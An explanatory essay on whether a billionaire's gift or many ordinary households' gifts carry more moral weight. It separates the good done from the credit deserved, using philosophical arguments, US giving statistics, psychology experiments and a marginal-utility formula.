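# One Large Donor or Thousands of Ordinary Donors: Whose Giving Counts for More, and How to Measure It

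## The question and its two meanings

The moral weight of a charitable gift can mean the good it does or the credit its giver deserves. The difference usually matters little. It becomes important when someone asks whether a very rich person's gift counts for more than the gifts of thousands of ordinary people, because one gift can do more good than another while its giver deserves less credit. The subject belongs to ethics and to welfare economics, which studies how well off people are.

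The psychologist Steven Pinker (2008) opened an essay in *The New York Times Magazine* by asking who is the most admirable of Mother Teresa, the nun who ministered to the poor of Calcutta, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Norman Borlaug, an agronomist. Pinker thought most people would easily choose Mother Teresa. The Vatican had beatified her, she had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Americans in one poll had ranked her the most admired person of the twentieth century. Gates, by contrast, had been hit in the face with a pie, and few readers would have heard of Borlaug.

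Pinker then looked at results, which made the ranking seem less obvious. Borlaug began the "Green Revolution", which used agricultural science to reduce hunger, and admirers credit him with saving a billion lives. Gates had calculated that his fortune would relieve the most misery if it went to fighting malaria, diarrhoea and parasites. By Pinker's account, Mother Teresa's missions had plenty of money but gave their patients few painkillers and dangerously crude medical care. The three reputations were "so out of line with the good they have done" that Pinker treated the mismatch as a moral illusion, similar to an optical illusion.

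Whether ranking Mother Teresa above Borlaug is an illusion depends on what people admire her for. If admiration is an estimate of how much someone has helped, the ranking is a mistake. But someone could know all of Pinker's facts and still admire her more than Gates, because she lived as an ascetic among the sick while he gave away money he would never miss. That person has made no error about lives saved, because they are judging what each giver deserves rather than what each achieved. Perhaps this is why Pinker doubted that the examples would persuade anyone to prefer Gates for sainthood.

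The good a gift does lies in its effects on other people. Praiseworthiness, the credit a person deserves for an act, depends on how much the giver gave up, why they gave, and perhaps whether they had a duty to give anyway. Philosophers disagree about which of these factors count. Credit is hard to assign even for the billion lives credited to Borlaug, since many plant breeders and farmers helped save them and some of the gains might have come without him.

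### Welfare, utility and one more dollar

Dollars are a poor measure of the good a gift does, because a thousand dollars can change a poor family's year but make little or no difference to a millionaire. Economists and philosophers therefore talk about welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Utility is the number that represents welfare in a formula, so saying that a gift raises someone's utility just means that the person is better off.

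Marginal utility is the welfare a person gains from one more dollar or loses from one fewer. An extra dollar lets someone with three dollars to last the day buy more food, while someone with three thousand dollars in the bank would hardly notice it. Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls as people get richer, though they disagree about how fast it falls.

A dollar does more for a poor recipient than for a rich one, which is most of the reason for giving to the poor. Giving up a dollar also reduces a rich giver's welfare less than a poor giver's. Sacrifice here means the welfare a giver loses by giving, not the number of dollars given, so a person can give an enormous sum and sacrifice almost nothing.

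### One gift of $10 million, or 10,000 gifts of $1,000

Suppose one donor worth $10 billion gives $10 million. Alternatively, suppose 10,000 households with incomes of $60,000 a year give $1,000 each, for the same total. Either way, 10,000 poor households that live on $1,000 a year receive $1,000 each, which doubles their income for one year.

The large donor has given 0.1 per cent of a fortune, and each ordinary household about 1.7 per cent of a year's income. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of wealth and the second a share of income, so the households were not necessarily about seventeen times as generous. If the fortune earns 5 per cent a year, it brings in $500 million, and the $10 million gift is 2 per cent of that, a slightly larger share of income than the households gave.

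Neither percentage measures sacrifice. The large donor still has $9.99 billion and will live as before. A household that earns $60,000 and gives $1,000 probably goes without something, such as a family holiday, or has less saved in case someone loses a job.

The example deliberately keeps the total, the recipients and their use of the money the same on both sides, so nobody can settle the matter by pointing out that one side chose a better charity. The two meanings of moral weight still favor different sides. If we measure the good done and count everyone's welfare, including the givers', the billionaire's gift leaves people slightly better off. The poor households gain the same amount in both cases, but the 10,000 ordinary households together give up more welfare than the billionaire, who hardly feels the gift. If we measure credit instead, and credit grows with sacrifice, as many people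 believe, that larger sacrifice means the ordinary households deserve more.

Welfare adds up across people, at least on the usual view in welfare economics, so if 10,000 households each lose a little, the total loss may be large. It is much less clear that credit adds up this way. Someone might think that each household deserves more credit than the billionaire and still find it odd to say that the 10,000 together deserve more than 10,000 times as much. The question "Does the rich donor deserve more credit than the others?" could therefore compare the donor with any one household or with all of them together, and the two comparisons may have different answers.

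Real gifts differ in most of the ways that the example keeps equal. A billionaire can pay a staff to look for better uses of the money, or finance a project that needs millions before it can start. A billionaire can also decide alone what 10,000 households would have decided separately. And any gift, large or small, may pay for something that other people would have paid for anyway. Each of these can change the comparison, and its effect is easier to see when the two sides start out equal.

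### What Americans actually give

Comparing equal totals shows whether it matters, dollar for dollar, who gives. In practice the totals are seldom equal, and one rich person often gives more than thousands of people combined. A comparison of actual totals shows how much good each side does with what it gives. If the donor worth $10 billion gave $100 million while the 10,000 households still gave their $10 million, the donor could help ten times as many poor households in the same way and would do about ten times as much good. Few people would say the donor also deserves ten times the credit, since $100 million is still only 1 per cent of the fortune.

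Giving USA (2026), the annual estimate by researchers at Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy, put all giving to US charities in 2025 at $617.2 billion. That was up 5.7 per cent from 2024, or 3.0 per cent after inflation.

| Source of gifts in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Living individuals | 394.2 | 64% |
| Foundations | 117.15 | 19% |
| Bequests | 62.19 | 10% |
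| Corporations | 43.67 | 7% |

The researchers estimate these figures mainly from statistical models, tax data and economic indicators, and they revise each year's numbers for two or three years as the final tax data arrive.

Individuals gave 80 per cent of the total in 1985, according to ABC News' *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Their present share, 64 per cent, is the second-lowest ever, according to Giving USA's lead analyst in Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Both figures include every living donor, billionaires among them, so they don't show how much the share from ordinary people has changed. Bequests come mainly from the wealthiest Americans, as the same analyst points out, and much of the money that foundations hand out began as a rich person's fortune. The share from ordinary households must therefore be below 64 per cent, but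 Giving USA's totals by source are too coarse to show how far below.

The researchers separately count megagifts, which they define as contributions of more than 0.1 per cent of the year's total. For 2025 that meant $600 million or more, as much as 600,000 households would give at $1,000 each. Megagifts came to $19.2 billion, or 3.1 per cent of the $617.2 billion total. ABC News reported them as "roughly 4%" of the dollars that individuals gave. That is a little low, since $19.2 billion is 4.9 per cent of what living individuals gave. The share is 4.2 per cent if bequests are included, and ABC News probably did include them, because one of the largest megagifts was a bequest.

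Four donors account for more than nine-tenths of the megagifts, $17.75 billion in all. MacKenzie Scott, the novelist once married to Amazon's founder, gave $6.65 billion over the year. Michael Bloomberg gave $4.3 billion and Gates $3.7 billion. The estate of Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Gates and died in 2018, gave $3.1 billion. Each figure is the donor's total, not a single cheque.

It would take 6.65 million households giving $1,000 each to match Scott's year, and more at the amounts small donors typically give. *Making Sense of GivingTuesday 2025*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, reports that 38.1 million people took part in GivingTuesday, the annual day of giving after Thanksgiving, and that it raised $4.0 billion, or about $105 for each participant. Scott gave two-thirds more in the year than all of them raised that day, though they will have given on other days too.

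So one large donor can easily outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, or in Scott's case millions, but the very largest donors as a group do not outweigh everyone else. Without the megagifts of 2025, about 97 per cent of American giving that year would have remained, a good part of it from rich people whose gifts were smaller.

### Fewer donors, more dollars

The Fundraising Effectiveness Project counts how many people give, which Giving USA does not. A charity of the Association of Fundraising Professionals (AFP) runs the project with GivingTuesday, pooling the records of firms that supply charities with fundraising software. NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base* reported that the project's records for 2025 covered more than 15,000 charities, about 7.8 million donors and $13.2 billion in gifts. The number of donors fell by 3.6 per cent from the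 year before, the fifth yearly fall in a row, while the dollars rose by 5 per cent. AFP gives the rise in dollars a margin of half a percentage point either way. In 2024, donors fell by 4.5 per cent and dollars rose by 3.5 per cent, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Donor Base Continues to Decline, FEP Report Says* (2025).

The losses seem to have slowed since. In July the Fundraising Effectiveness Project (2026) estimated that 0.8 per cent fewer people gave in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a drop of 2.3 per cent in the same quarter of 2025. Its October release put the fall at 1.6 per cent for the first half of 2026, while dollars given rose 6.6 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown is real, because the Project changed its method in 2026, including its panel of charities and its allowance for gifts that enter the records late (The NonProfit Times,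 *Fewer Donors, More Dollars, New Methodology At FEP*, 2026). The 3.6 per cent fall for 2025 and the 1.6 per cent fall for the first half of 2026 are therefore not strictly comparable.

The panel's $13.2 billion is also only about 2 per cent of Giving USA's total for American charity, and the panel leaves out charities whose software suppliers don't take part. A donor who switches from a charity in the panel to one outside it would look like a lost donor, which may account for some of the fall. It is harder to explain five falls in five years that way, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

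People who give between $1 and $100 make up 51.6 per cent of the donors in the panel. In the first half of 2026, their number fell by 4.2 per cent and their dollars by 4.4 per cent, while the number of donors in every larger size group grew or held steady, according to The NonProfit Times' *Data* (2026). Donors who give more than $5,000 a year are 2.9 per cent of the total and provide 76.4 per cent of the money, so the average donor in this group gives about 108 times as much as the average donor below it.

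More than half of the real donors in the panel gave $100 or less, so the example's ordinary household, which gives $1,000, is fairly generous by comparison.

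## Sacrifice and the credit a giver deserves

The argument that small givers can deserve more credit than rich ones is at least as old as the Gospel of Mark. In chapter 12, Jesus watches people put money into the treasury of the Temple in Jerusalem. Many rich people put in large sums, and a poor widow puts in two small copper coins, the "mites" of the King James Bible. Jesus tells his disciples that she has put in more than all the others, because they gave what they could spare and she gave everything she had to live on.

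Jesus says that a poor widow who gave two coins gave more than the rich. Her coins would have bought very little, so she can't have done more good than they did. She gave more only if a gift is measured by how much the giver gives up. Some commentators read the remark as sorrow rather than praise, because Jesus has just condemned scribes who devour widows' houses, but on that reading too, her loss is what matters about the gift.

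The same reasoning applies to the large donor and the 10,000 ordinary households:

1. The more a giver sacrifices, the more credit the giver deserves.
2. Giving $10 million costs the large donor less welfare than giving $1,000 costs an ordinary household.
3. So the large donor deserves less credit than an ordinary household.

Few people will dispute that ordinary donors sacrifice more, though how much more depends on how fast marginal utility falls. The claim that credit rises with sacrifice is more doubtful. Most people who believe it probably mean that it holds when other things are equal, and here they aren't, because the large donor's gift helps 10,000 poor households while one ordinary household's gift helps only one. The conclusion follows only if sacrifice matters enough to outweigh doing ten thousand times as much good.

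Comparing the large donor with all 10,000 households at once would avoid this difficulty, but only if their credit adds up.

### Three people who give $10,000 more

The claim about sacrifice is easiest to test when the good done is the same. In *But Does It Hurt?*, the philosopher Peter Murphy describes three people who each start to give an extra $10,000 a year to effective charities. Sally takes home $60,000 a year and was already giving away half. She now lives on $20,000, having sold her car and moved to a smaller, much cheaper apartment, and her life is significantly worse. Nora inherited an investment that pays $10,000 a year and signed the payments over to charity, and her life hasn't changed. Brenda inherited a small apartment building, where she now lives as landlord, and she gives away the rent she collects and the rent she no longer has to pay. She likes her new apartment better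 than the old one, and some of the tenants have become her best friends.

Murphy finds it intuitive that Sally is highly praiseworthy, while Nora and Brenda deserve only some praise. This supports a modest version of the claim, that when two gifts do equal good, the giver who sacrifices more deserves more credit. But it leaves open why Sally deserves more. Her loss might make her giving a better act than Nora's, or the three acts might be equally good and her loss might affect only how much praise she deserves. Murphy argues that the acts are equally good.

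One of Murphy's reasons is that it would be strange for harm to make an act better. If Sally's gift is better than Nora's because giving it harmed Sally, then that harm is part of what makes the gift good. Murphy compares this with retributivism, the view that punishment can be right partly because the wrongdoer suffers. Retributivists can at least explain their view by saying that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. But Sally has done nothing wrong, and Murphy is "at a loss" for any other explanation of how harming an innocent person could make a gift morally better. The donor's sacrifice also doesn't help the recipients, since an extra $1,000 does a poor family the same good whether or not the donor went without a holiday.

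Murphy's other reason comes from a variant of the case in which Sally didn't foresee how much worse her life would get and resents it permanently. She gives the same money and loses the same comforts, but Murphy thinks she no longer deserves the highest praise. Since her giving is the same in both versions, the lower praise must reflect something about her as a person. This is weaker evidence than the point about harm. It shows that a giver's attitude can affect praise without affecting the act, but someone could still hold that the loss makes the act better in both versions and that resentment reduces the credit Sally deserves.

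A defender of painful giving might reply that pain shows how close a person has come to giving all they can. Murphy answers with Brenda, whose friendships and nicer home make her happier but can't be turned into cash for charity, so she may have given as large a share of what she could give as Sally has. That answer works for Brenda but not for the large donor, whose remaining $9.99 billion could help many more poor households. The complaint against the large donor, though, is about the good left undone, and it would hold whether or not giving the rest would hurt.

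A loss does not always earn credit, either. Murphy's fourth character, Natalie, makes the same sacrifices as Sally after turning down a promotion that would have paid her another $10,000 for the same duties. Her giving is still good, but her hardship is merely baffling. A sacrifice can also do too little good. In *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2018) discusses a case of Derek Parfit's in which someone can do nothing, save a stranger's right arm at great personal loss, or save both of the stranger's arms at the same loss. Parfit thought that doing nothing would be permissible but saving only one arm would be wrong. The rescuer who saves one arm loses as much as one who saves both, but it's hard to believe that they deserve the same credit.

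### Motive, and what a sacrifice is evidence of

Many philosophers would say that credit depends on why people give, and that how much they sacrifice is at most evidence of their motives. In Immanuel Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business does the right thing but earns no moral credit. Nomy Arpaly gives an example about charity in *Moral Worth*. Two people who donate equal sums to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because an accountant urged it, do not deserve the same praise, even though their gifts are equally good.

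Arpaly argues that people are praiseworthy for doing the right thing when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praiseworthy the more deeply they care about those reasons. Arpaly compares three people who all give for good reasons. One cares so much about others that she would keep helping them even if she were severely depressed. Another helps as long as nothing in her own life is going badly. The third gets a call from a charity on a Sunday morning, thinks "why not?", and donates because her credit card is within reach of the bed. All three may do equal good, but the first deserves the most credit and the third very little.

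On this account, sacrifice matters only as evidence of how much the giver cares, because the more people care about something, the more it takes to stop them from acting on it. When an ordinary household gives $1,000 and goes without a holiday, its concern for the poor is strong enough to outweigh the holiday. The large donor who gives $10 million gives up almost nothing, so the gift alone doesn't show whether the donor cares just as deeply or is more like the woman with the credit card. If Arpaly is right, the argument from sacrifice gives us reason to be more confident that the household deserves credit, but it doesn't prove that the large donor deserves less.

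Daniel Miller, in *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, argues that sacrifice is more than evidence of a person's attitudes. His example is Desmond Doss, a pacifist who served as an American army medic and refused to touch a gun. In 1945, after the rest of his battalion had retreated from a ridge on Okinawa, Doss stayed behind under fire and lowered wounded men down the cliff one at a time. He is credited with saving 75 of them in twelve hours. Miller then imagines a second Doss with exactly the same beliefs, courage and concern, who breaks a leg on the climb and spends the battle in his tent. Uninjured, this man would have done everything Doss did. Philosophers who think that people are ultimately responsible only for their attitudes seem to have to say that the two men deserve equal praise, which Miller finds highly implausible.

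The 75 lives Doss saved can't be the whole explanation for why he deserves more praise than the man in the tent. In another version of Miller's example, an unseen sniper kills every man Doss lowers to safety, and Doss still deserves more praise. Miller argues that the rest of the explanation is the effort Doss made, the sacrifice he accepted, or both. A loss counts as a sacrifice only if the person acts for some end and the loss is among the outcomes they could expect. That condition would explain why a Sally who never saw her hardship coming deserves less.

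Suppose the large donor is as good a person as the widow and would have given the last two coins in her place. If Miller is right, the donor still deserves less credit than the widow, who actually gave them. But Miller leaves open whether effort or sacrifice explains Doss's extra credit. This matters a great deal for gifts of money, because sending either $1,000 or $10 million takes little effort. If effort alone earned Doss his extra credit, the household and the large donor would deserve about the same credit.

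### Difficulty and the miser

Effort and sacrifice are both kinds of difficulty, and Dana Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, defends the view that each can affect how much credit a person deserves. A person can make a great sacrifice with little effort. In an example of Nelkin's that Miller quotes, a soldier throws herself on a grenade to save her comrades, an enormous sacrifice that she may make without any struggle.

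The opposite happens with misers. *How morality might ask less of scrooges (and more of kinder folks)* (2015), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, describes a Scrooge who loses as much well-being by giving a few pennies as the kinder Teresa would by giving away nearly everything. If a sacrifice is whatever loss the giver feels, a billionaire with Scrooge's temperament could sacrifice more with a $10 gift than an ordinary household does with $1,000. By the argument from sacrifice, the billionaire would then deserve more credit than the household, which few of the argument's supporters would accept.

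Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, reject felt loss for much the same reason. They ask when a person has fulfilled their duty to help people in severe need, but their answer would also suit the question of credit. They propose judging how burdensome a gift is by rough, shared standards of how hard it should reasonably be for someone in the giver's position. By those standards, giving 20 per cent of one's income is onerous for a poor person but not particularly onerous for a rich one, even if a particular rich person finds it agonising. On this view, we can still say that the large donor sacrifices less than the household, because the claim doesn't depend on how the donor feels.

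Brian McElwee (2022) argues in *Cost and psychological difficulty* that an act can be psychologically difficult apart from any loss to the person's welfare, and that this difficulty also limits how much morality can demand. Scrooge might then find it hard to give away pennies even though losing them would barely affect his welfare. McElwee writes about moral demands rather than praise, so whether overcoming that kind of difficulty earns any credit is a further question.

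Whether overcoming difficulty earns a giver more credit seems to depend on where the difficulty comes from. Arpaly considers someone who dislikes people and has to drag himself to help them even on a good day. She suspects that his concern for others is half-hearted, which makes him less praiseworthy. Miller judges people who fight their own bad desires more favorably, such as someone raised among racists who now sees that racism is evil and struggles against what remains of his own. But Miller also points out that a competing desire needn't be a fault. If Doss wanted to climb down the ridge to go home to his wife, having to overcome that wish doesn't make him less praiseworthy.

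Ordinary donors are mostly in Doss's position. They usually find $1,000 hard to give because of a decent concern for something else, such as a child's holiday or savings in case they lose a job. A billionaire who found $10 million hard to give would more likely be attached to the fortune itself. So if difficulty earns credit, the ordinary donor's difficulty is the better kind.

But difficulty may be the wrong thing to measure. Douglas (2014) discusses Nigel, whose good act takes extreme effort, and Janette, whose good act takes none, and finds it puzzling that both seem to deserve high praise. Some people are so kind that giving is easy for them, and it would be odd to think less of them for that.

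### Praise as a way to get more giving

Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, can judge praise the same way. Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a utilitarian deciding which qualities to praise should consider mainly how useful the praise will be, rather than how useful the quality is. He saw little point in encouraging a quality that people already have in excess.

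By this standard it might make sense to praise the large donor lavishly. Praise that persuades one billionaire to give another $10 million does as much good as praise that persuades 10,000 households to give another $1,000 each, and may be easier to arrange. Murphy suspects that current social norms reserve too much admiration for giving that hurts. If so, people who could do a lot of good without much pain get too little encouragement to do it. But honoring only billionaires might discourage everyone else, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

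Sidgwick's approach doesn't really answer who deserves more credit. Arpaly distinguishes how much praise a person deserves from how much others should give them, and only the second depends on what the praise will achieve. A charity may have good reasons to put a billionaire's name on a building even if a cleaner who gave $50 deserves more admiration.

### Whether credit adds up across people

Miller argues that one person's credit can build up over a series of acts, as Doss's did when he went back for one man after another. This is easier to accept than adding up the credit of 10,000 households, because one person did all the acts and can deserve the total, while no one made all 10,000 gifts.

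Miller takes people to be praiseworthy when responses such as gratitude and esteem are appropriate, and more praiseworthy when stronger responses are appropriate. If credit is a matter of how strongly to feel toward a person, it behaves like temperature. Ten thousand cups of warm water hold a lot of heat, but pouring them together doesn't make the water hotter. Each of 10,000 households may deserve some gratitude without anyone deserving 10,000 times as much.

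Perhaps credit adds up across givers, so a larger group of donors deserves more in total. One reason to think so is that if the poor households wanted to thank everyone who had helped them, they would write 10,000 letters to the ordinary donors and one to the billionaire. But simple addition has awkward results. If every gift earns at least a little credit, $10 million from ten million people who give a dollar each could easily earn more than the same sum from 10,000 households that went without something, even though none of the ten million would notice the loss.

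Adding up the credit each giver deserves would also reverse the lesson of the widow's story. Each rich person in the Temple gave something and presumably deserved a little credit for it, so enough of them would together deserve more than she did. Anyone who adds up credit to rank ordinary donors above the billionaire has to accept this result too.

Groups can sometimes deserve credit as groups. Barry and Lawford-Smith consider a state that taxes its citizens heavily to help the poor abroad, and suggest that the state might intend to help even though some of its citizens don't know about the aid or don't like it. Ten thousand people who planned a campaign together, each giving on condition that the rest did, would have some claim to be such a group, but 10,000 households that decide separately do not. So the case for giving ordinary donors more credit has to rest on comparing one household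 with the large donor, weighing the holiday and bit of security the household gives up against the ten thousand times as much good the large donor does.

### A donor who gives away nearly everything

Some real billionaires give away a much larger share of their fortunes than the large donor in the example. Tobias Jung, a professor of management at the University of St Andrews, compared several billionaires in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why Billionaire Philanthropy Might Not Be as Generous as You Think* (2024). Alice Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune, had given away about $1.5 billion, which Jung puts at 1.64 per cent of her $91.3 billion wealth. MacKenzie Scott had given more than $17 billion and was still worth $35.3 billion. Jung calls this almost half her wealth, although it is closer to a third if the $17 billion is added back to her fortune. The investor Warren Buffett had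 given around $60 billion and had promised to give away 99 per cent of his wealth, then $146.4 billion, during his life or at his death.

If credit depended on the share of wealth given, Buffett would deserve almost as much as the widow, who gave 100 per cent. He doesn't claim that much. "I am giving up nothing that has utility to me," he writes in his pledge, adding that it will not change his way of life or his children's. The remaining 1 per cent of $146.4 billion would be almost $1.5 billion.

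In the example, if the donor worth $10 billion gave away 99 per cent, the remaining $100 million would earn $5 million a year at a 5 per cent return, more than 80 times an ordinary household's income. To have an investment income of only $60,000, the donor would have to give away 99.988 per cent and keep $1.2 million. Nearly all of the material sacrifice lies in the last fraction of 1 per cent, which even the most generous billionaires usually keep. They may give up other things before that point, such as control of a company or the chance to make their children very rich, and some surely mind.

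Buffett deserves more credit on Arpaly's account than on the argument from sacrifice. Giving away 99 per cent of a fortune is a small sacrifice for a billionaire, but other billionaires would sacrifice equally little, and most of them don't give that much. Someone who does probably cares more about other people than they do, or less about being rich. So a gift that requires no sacrifice can still be some evidence of concern, if most people in the same position don't make it.

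### Money that may not be the donor's to give

All of this assumes that the large donor's fortune belongs to the donor, morally as well as legally. McMahan questions that assumption in discussing Leona Helmsley, a hotel owner who left an estate of between $3 billion and $8 billion. She left her dog $12 million, which her trustees later cut to $2 million. Most of the rest went to a charitable trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. The trust's mission had also included health care for poor people, especially children, but Helmsley deleted that purpose.

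Most people would say the money was hers, but McMahan thinks most of it was "legally but not morally hers to dispose of", because nobody could be morally justified in controlling so much. She was required to give away whatever she had no moral right to keep, and her wishes about where it went were morally irrelevant. That part of the fortune arguably belonged to nobody and should have gone wherever it would do the most good. Only giving from the remainder, which was morally hers, could be supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

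If McMahan is right, most of a billionaire's giving is more like returning a lost wallet than giving a present. Someone who returns a wallet deserves some credit, particularly if nobody would have found out, but we don't usually call it generosity. Giving up money one had no right to keep is also a doubtful sacrifice, even when it hurts. The large donor would then deserve even less credit than the argument from sacrifice implies.

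McMahan states this view without arguing for it in the chapter, and doesn't say how much money is too much. Even if the view is correct, people can deserve great credit for doing their duty. In Murphy's example, someone who promises a kidney to a stranger then has a duty to donate it, but the donation is no less admirable. Arpaly suggests something similar about the people who hid Jews from the Nazis. Hiding them may have been a duty, but it took such rare moral concern that those who did it deserve enormous praise, and those who failed to are not especially to blame. Billionaires who give back their fortunes may deserve some credit for the same reason, since almost all other billionaires keep theirs.

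The argument can also apply to ordinary donors. McMahan ends by suggesting that much less of the good people do may go beyond duty than they have supposed, since morality may require much more sacrifice of everyone. A household on $60,000 has sixty times the income of the poor households in the example. If the billionaire owes them most of a fortune, the household may well owe them $1,000. Neither gift would then go beyond duty, though the household would still have made the bigger sacrifice.

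Public opinion does not seem to support McMahan's view. Trager and Atari (2025), in *The immorality of too much money*, surveyed 4,351 people in 20 countries and found that people do not generally consider excessive wealth very immoral, though those in richer and more equal societies such as Belgium and Switzerland object to it more. Capital Research Center, an American organisation that studies philanthropy, quotes the psychologists Black and Davidai, who found that people think rich individuals who spend their money charitably are more moral and so regard their fortunes as "hard-earned and well-deserved". The people in these experiments judged the right to a fortune by the giving, whereas McMahan judges a gift by how much the giver had a right to own. If McMahan is correct, they were mistaken, because giving some money away cannot show that one was entitled to the rest.

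### How people actually hand out praise

Other people might not share philosophers' intuitions about Sally and Nora. In *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, the psychologist Samuel Johnson (2019) tested whether ordinary people's praise depends more on what a gift costs or on what it achieves. In Study 1, Johnson recruited 598 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 65 who failed an attention check. Participants read about a donation and rated how praiseworthy it was from 0 to 10. In one version, Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a health charity, and her money cures the blindness of either one child or ten children in Ethiopia. Different people saw different combinations, so nobody could compare a cheap cure with an expensive one.

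Praise rose with the size of the gift (b = 0.40) but not significantly with the number of people helped (b = 0.08). Johnson coded the three gift sizes one unit apart, so each tenfold increase in the gift added 0.40 points of praise. The two numbers of people helped were coded two units apart, so helping ten times as many people added about 0.16 points. Both effects are small, and even a gift a hundred times larger raised praise by less than one point out of ten.

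The gap between the two effects is less certain than Johnson's summary suggests. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.18 to 0.61 points for a tenfold larger gift and from −0.12 to 0.44 for ten times as many people helped. In a repeat of the study with American beneficiaries, the coefficients were 0.39 for the gift and 0.11 for the number helped, and in Study 2 they were 0.25 and 0.14. All three estimates for the number helped are above zero, so people probably give a little credit for results, though less than for the size of the gift.

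Johnson measures sacrifice by the dollars given, which is the main weakness when comparing rich and ordinary donors. No gift exceeded $2,000, and Study 1 gave no information about the donors' incomes. If nothing else is known about two people, it is reasonable to guess that the one who gave $2,000 sacrificed more than the one who gave $20. But by the same rule, a billionaire's gift of $10 million would deserve more praise than the household's $1,000, which is the opposite of what Jesus said about the widow.

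In Study 2, Johnson told another 600 recruits, 91 of whom failed the attention check, about donors with a record of generosity. One donor, Rob, is a receptionist who earns about $31,000 a year and gives away about 30 per cent of it. Once people knew this, the size of a single gift affected their praise less and had no significant effect on how they rated Rob's character. That fits Arpaly's idea that a sacrifice is evidence of concern, since one gift adds little evidence about a man who already gives away almost a third of his income. But larger gifts still received somewhat more praise, so people may also credit the sacrifice itself, as Miller does. Study 2 mentioned incomes but didn't test whether a richer donor gets less praise for the same gift, so it can't separate the effect of dollars from that of sacrifice either.

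When Johnson replaced money with time, the result reversed. People praised volunteers more when they helped more people (b = 0.17), but the amount of time volunteers gave made no significant difference (b = 0.09). Johnson suggests that people hold volunteers responsible for results because volunteers do the work themselves, while donors of money leave it to a charity. By that reasoning, a large donor who hires staff to choose projects and follow them closely may earn more credit for the results than someone who only writes a cheque.

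Some evidence also suggests that extra generosity earns little extra praise. Johnson cites work by the psychologists Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, whose participants did not find highly generous acts more praiseworthy than slightly generous ones. *It pays to be nice, but not really nice*, a study of reputation in seven countries, found a similar pattern. If this holds for very large sums, people may admire a billionaire who gives $10 million hardly more than one who gives $1 million.

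Experiments that show or hide givers' incomes are the closest test of the widow's story. The University of Exeter's *People can make assumptions about someone's generosity* describes such experiments by the economist Oliver Hauser and colleagues. Participants who knew only the sums penalised people who had given less, without realising that these givers had given a larger share of their income. When participants also saw the incomes, they penalised the rich for giving a smaller percentage, even when the rich had given more dollars. One experiment used real figures for donations to parent-teacher associations in five American school districts.

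Most people seem to share something like the Gospel's view once they know what the givers earn. They may still give the rich too much credit by its standard, since giving the same percentage of income is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one. The experiments also measured penalties for giving too little, and someone who thinks a billionaire should have given more might still admire the gift.

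People also seem to expect more of the rich, though how much they expect depends partly on their own income. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* asked people what share of a sum of money a wealthy person should give to either a fellow millionaire or someone on a low income. *Passing the buck to the wealthier* (2020) asked how much someone with a given income should donate to charity each year. The answers depended on the donor's income, as one would expect if giving hurts the rich less, but also on how that income compared with the respondent's own. Diminishing marginal utility can't justify this second effect, because a gift is the same sacrifice for a billionaire whoever is judging it. A household on $60,000 and a millionaire will probably disagree about how much a billionaire ought to give, and each will tend to think that people richer than themselves have the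 larger duty.

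## Diminishing marginal utility and the cost of a gift

An ordinary household's sacrifice could be twice a billionaire's or a million times as large, depending on how fast marginal utility falls as income rises. The same rate largely determines how much good the gift does, because moving a dollar from a household on $60,000 to one on $1,000 adds more welfare if marginal utility falls fast. Economists usually express this rate as the elasticity of marginal utility, written η (eta), which is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1 per cent.

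### A formula for the value of a dollar

The standard formula is the isoelastic utility function, in which η is the same at every income. A person with income y has utility

u(y) = y^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

unless η is exactly 1. The formula would then divide by zero, so economists use u(y) = ln(y), the natural logarithm of income, instead. In both cases marginal utility is

u′(y) = 1 / y^η

The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between people mean anything. Economists therefore pick a reference income, often the median, and divide everyone's marginal utility by the marginal utility at that income. This gives each person's dollars a weight:

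weight = (reference income / income)^η

If the reference income is $60,000, a dollar for a household with an income of $1,000 has a weight of 60 when η = 1 and 3,600 when η = 2. When η = 0, every dollar has a weight of 1, and moving money from rich to poor adds nothing to total welfare.

A weight is accurate only for small changes. The poor households in the example double their income, so the last dollar of the $1,000 adds less to their welfare than the first. With η = 1, the gift adds only 69 per cent of the welfare that a weight of 60 would imply.

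The formula also helps in judging which values of η are believable. With η = 2, a household on $60,000 that became infinitely rich would gain only as much welfare as it would lose by falling to $30,000. Anyone who thinks great wealth is worth more than that should prefer a lower η. Log utility (η = 1) has no such ceiling, because each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare.

### How economists estimate η

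Most estimates of η come from how households spread their spending over time. When interest rates rise, people can gain by spending less now and more later, but the faster marginal utility falls, the less willing they are to have a lean year followed by a rich one. Other economists study demand for a broad good such as food. If the benefit of eating doesn't depend on what else a household buys, they can work out η from how food purchases respond to income and prices.

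Insurance gives another estimate, because people who pay more in premiums than they expect to claim must think a loss would hurt more than an equal gain would help. Researchers can also compare people's incomes with how satisfied they say they are, or have volunteers divide a sum of money between an early payment and a later one that earns interest. Or they can survey experts. In one survey, more than 200 specialists in discounting, the practice of weighing future costs and benefits against present ones, gave a mean answer of 1.3 and a median of 1.

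The oddest method starts from the income tax. Suppose a government sets its rates so that every taxpayer loses the same amount of welfare. With isoelastic utility, that means

1 − marginal rate = (1 − average rate)^η

where the marginal rate is the tax on the last dollar earned. If someone pays 20 per cent of their income in tax and 30 per cent on the last dollar, η must be about 1.6. The obvious objection is that governments don't aim at equal sacrifice, or at least not only at that, since they also care about work incentives and votes.

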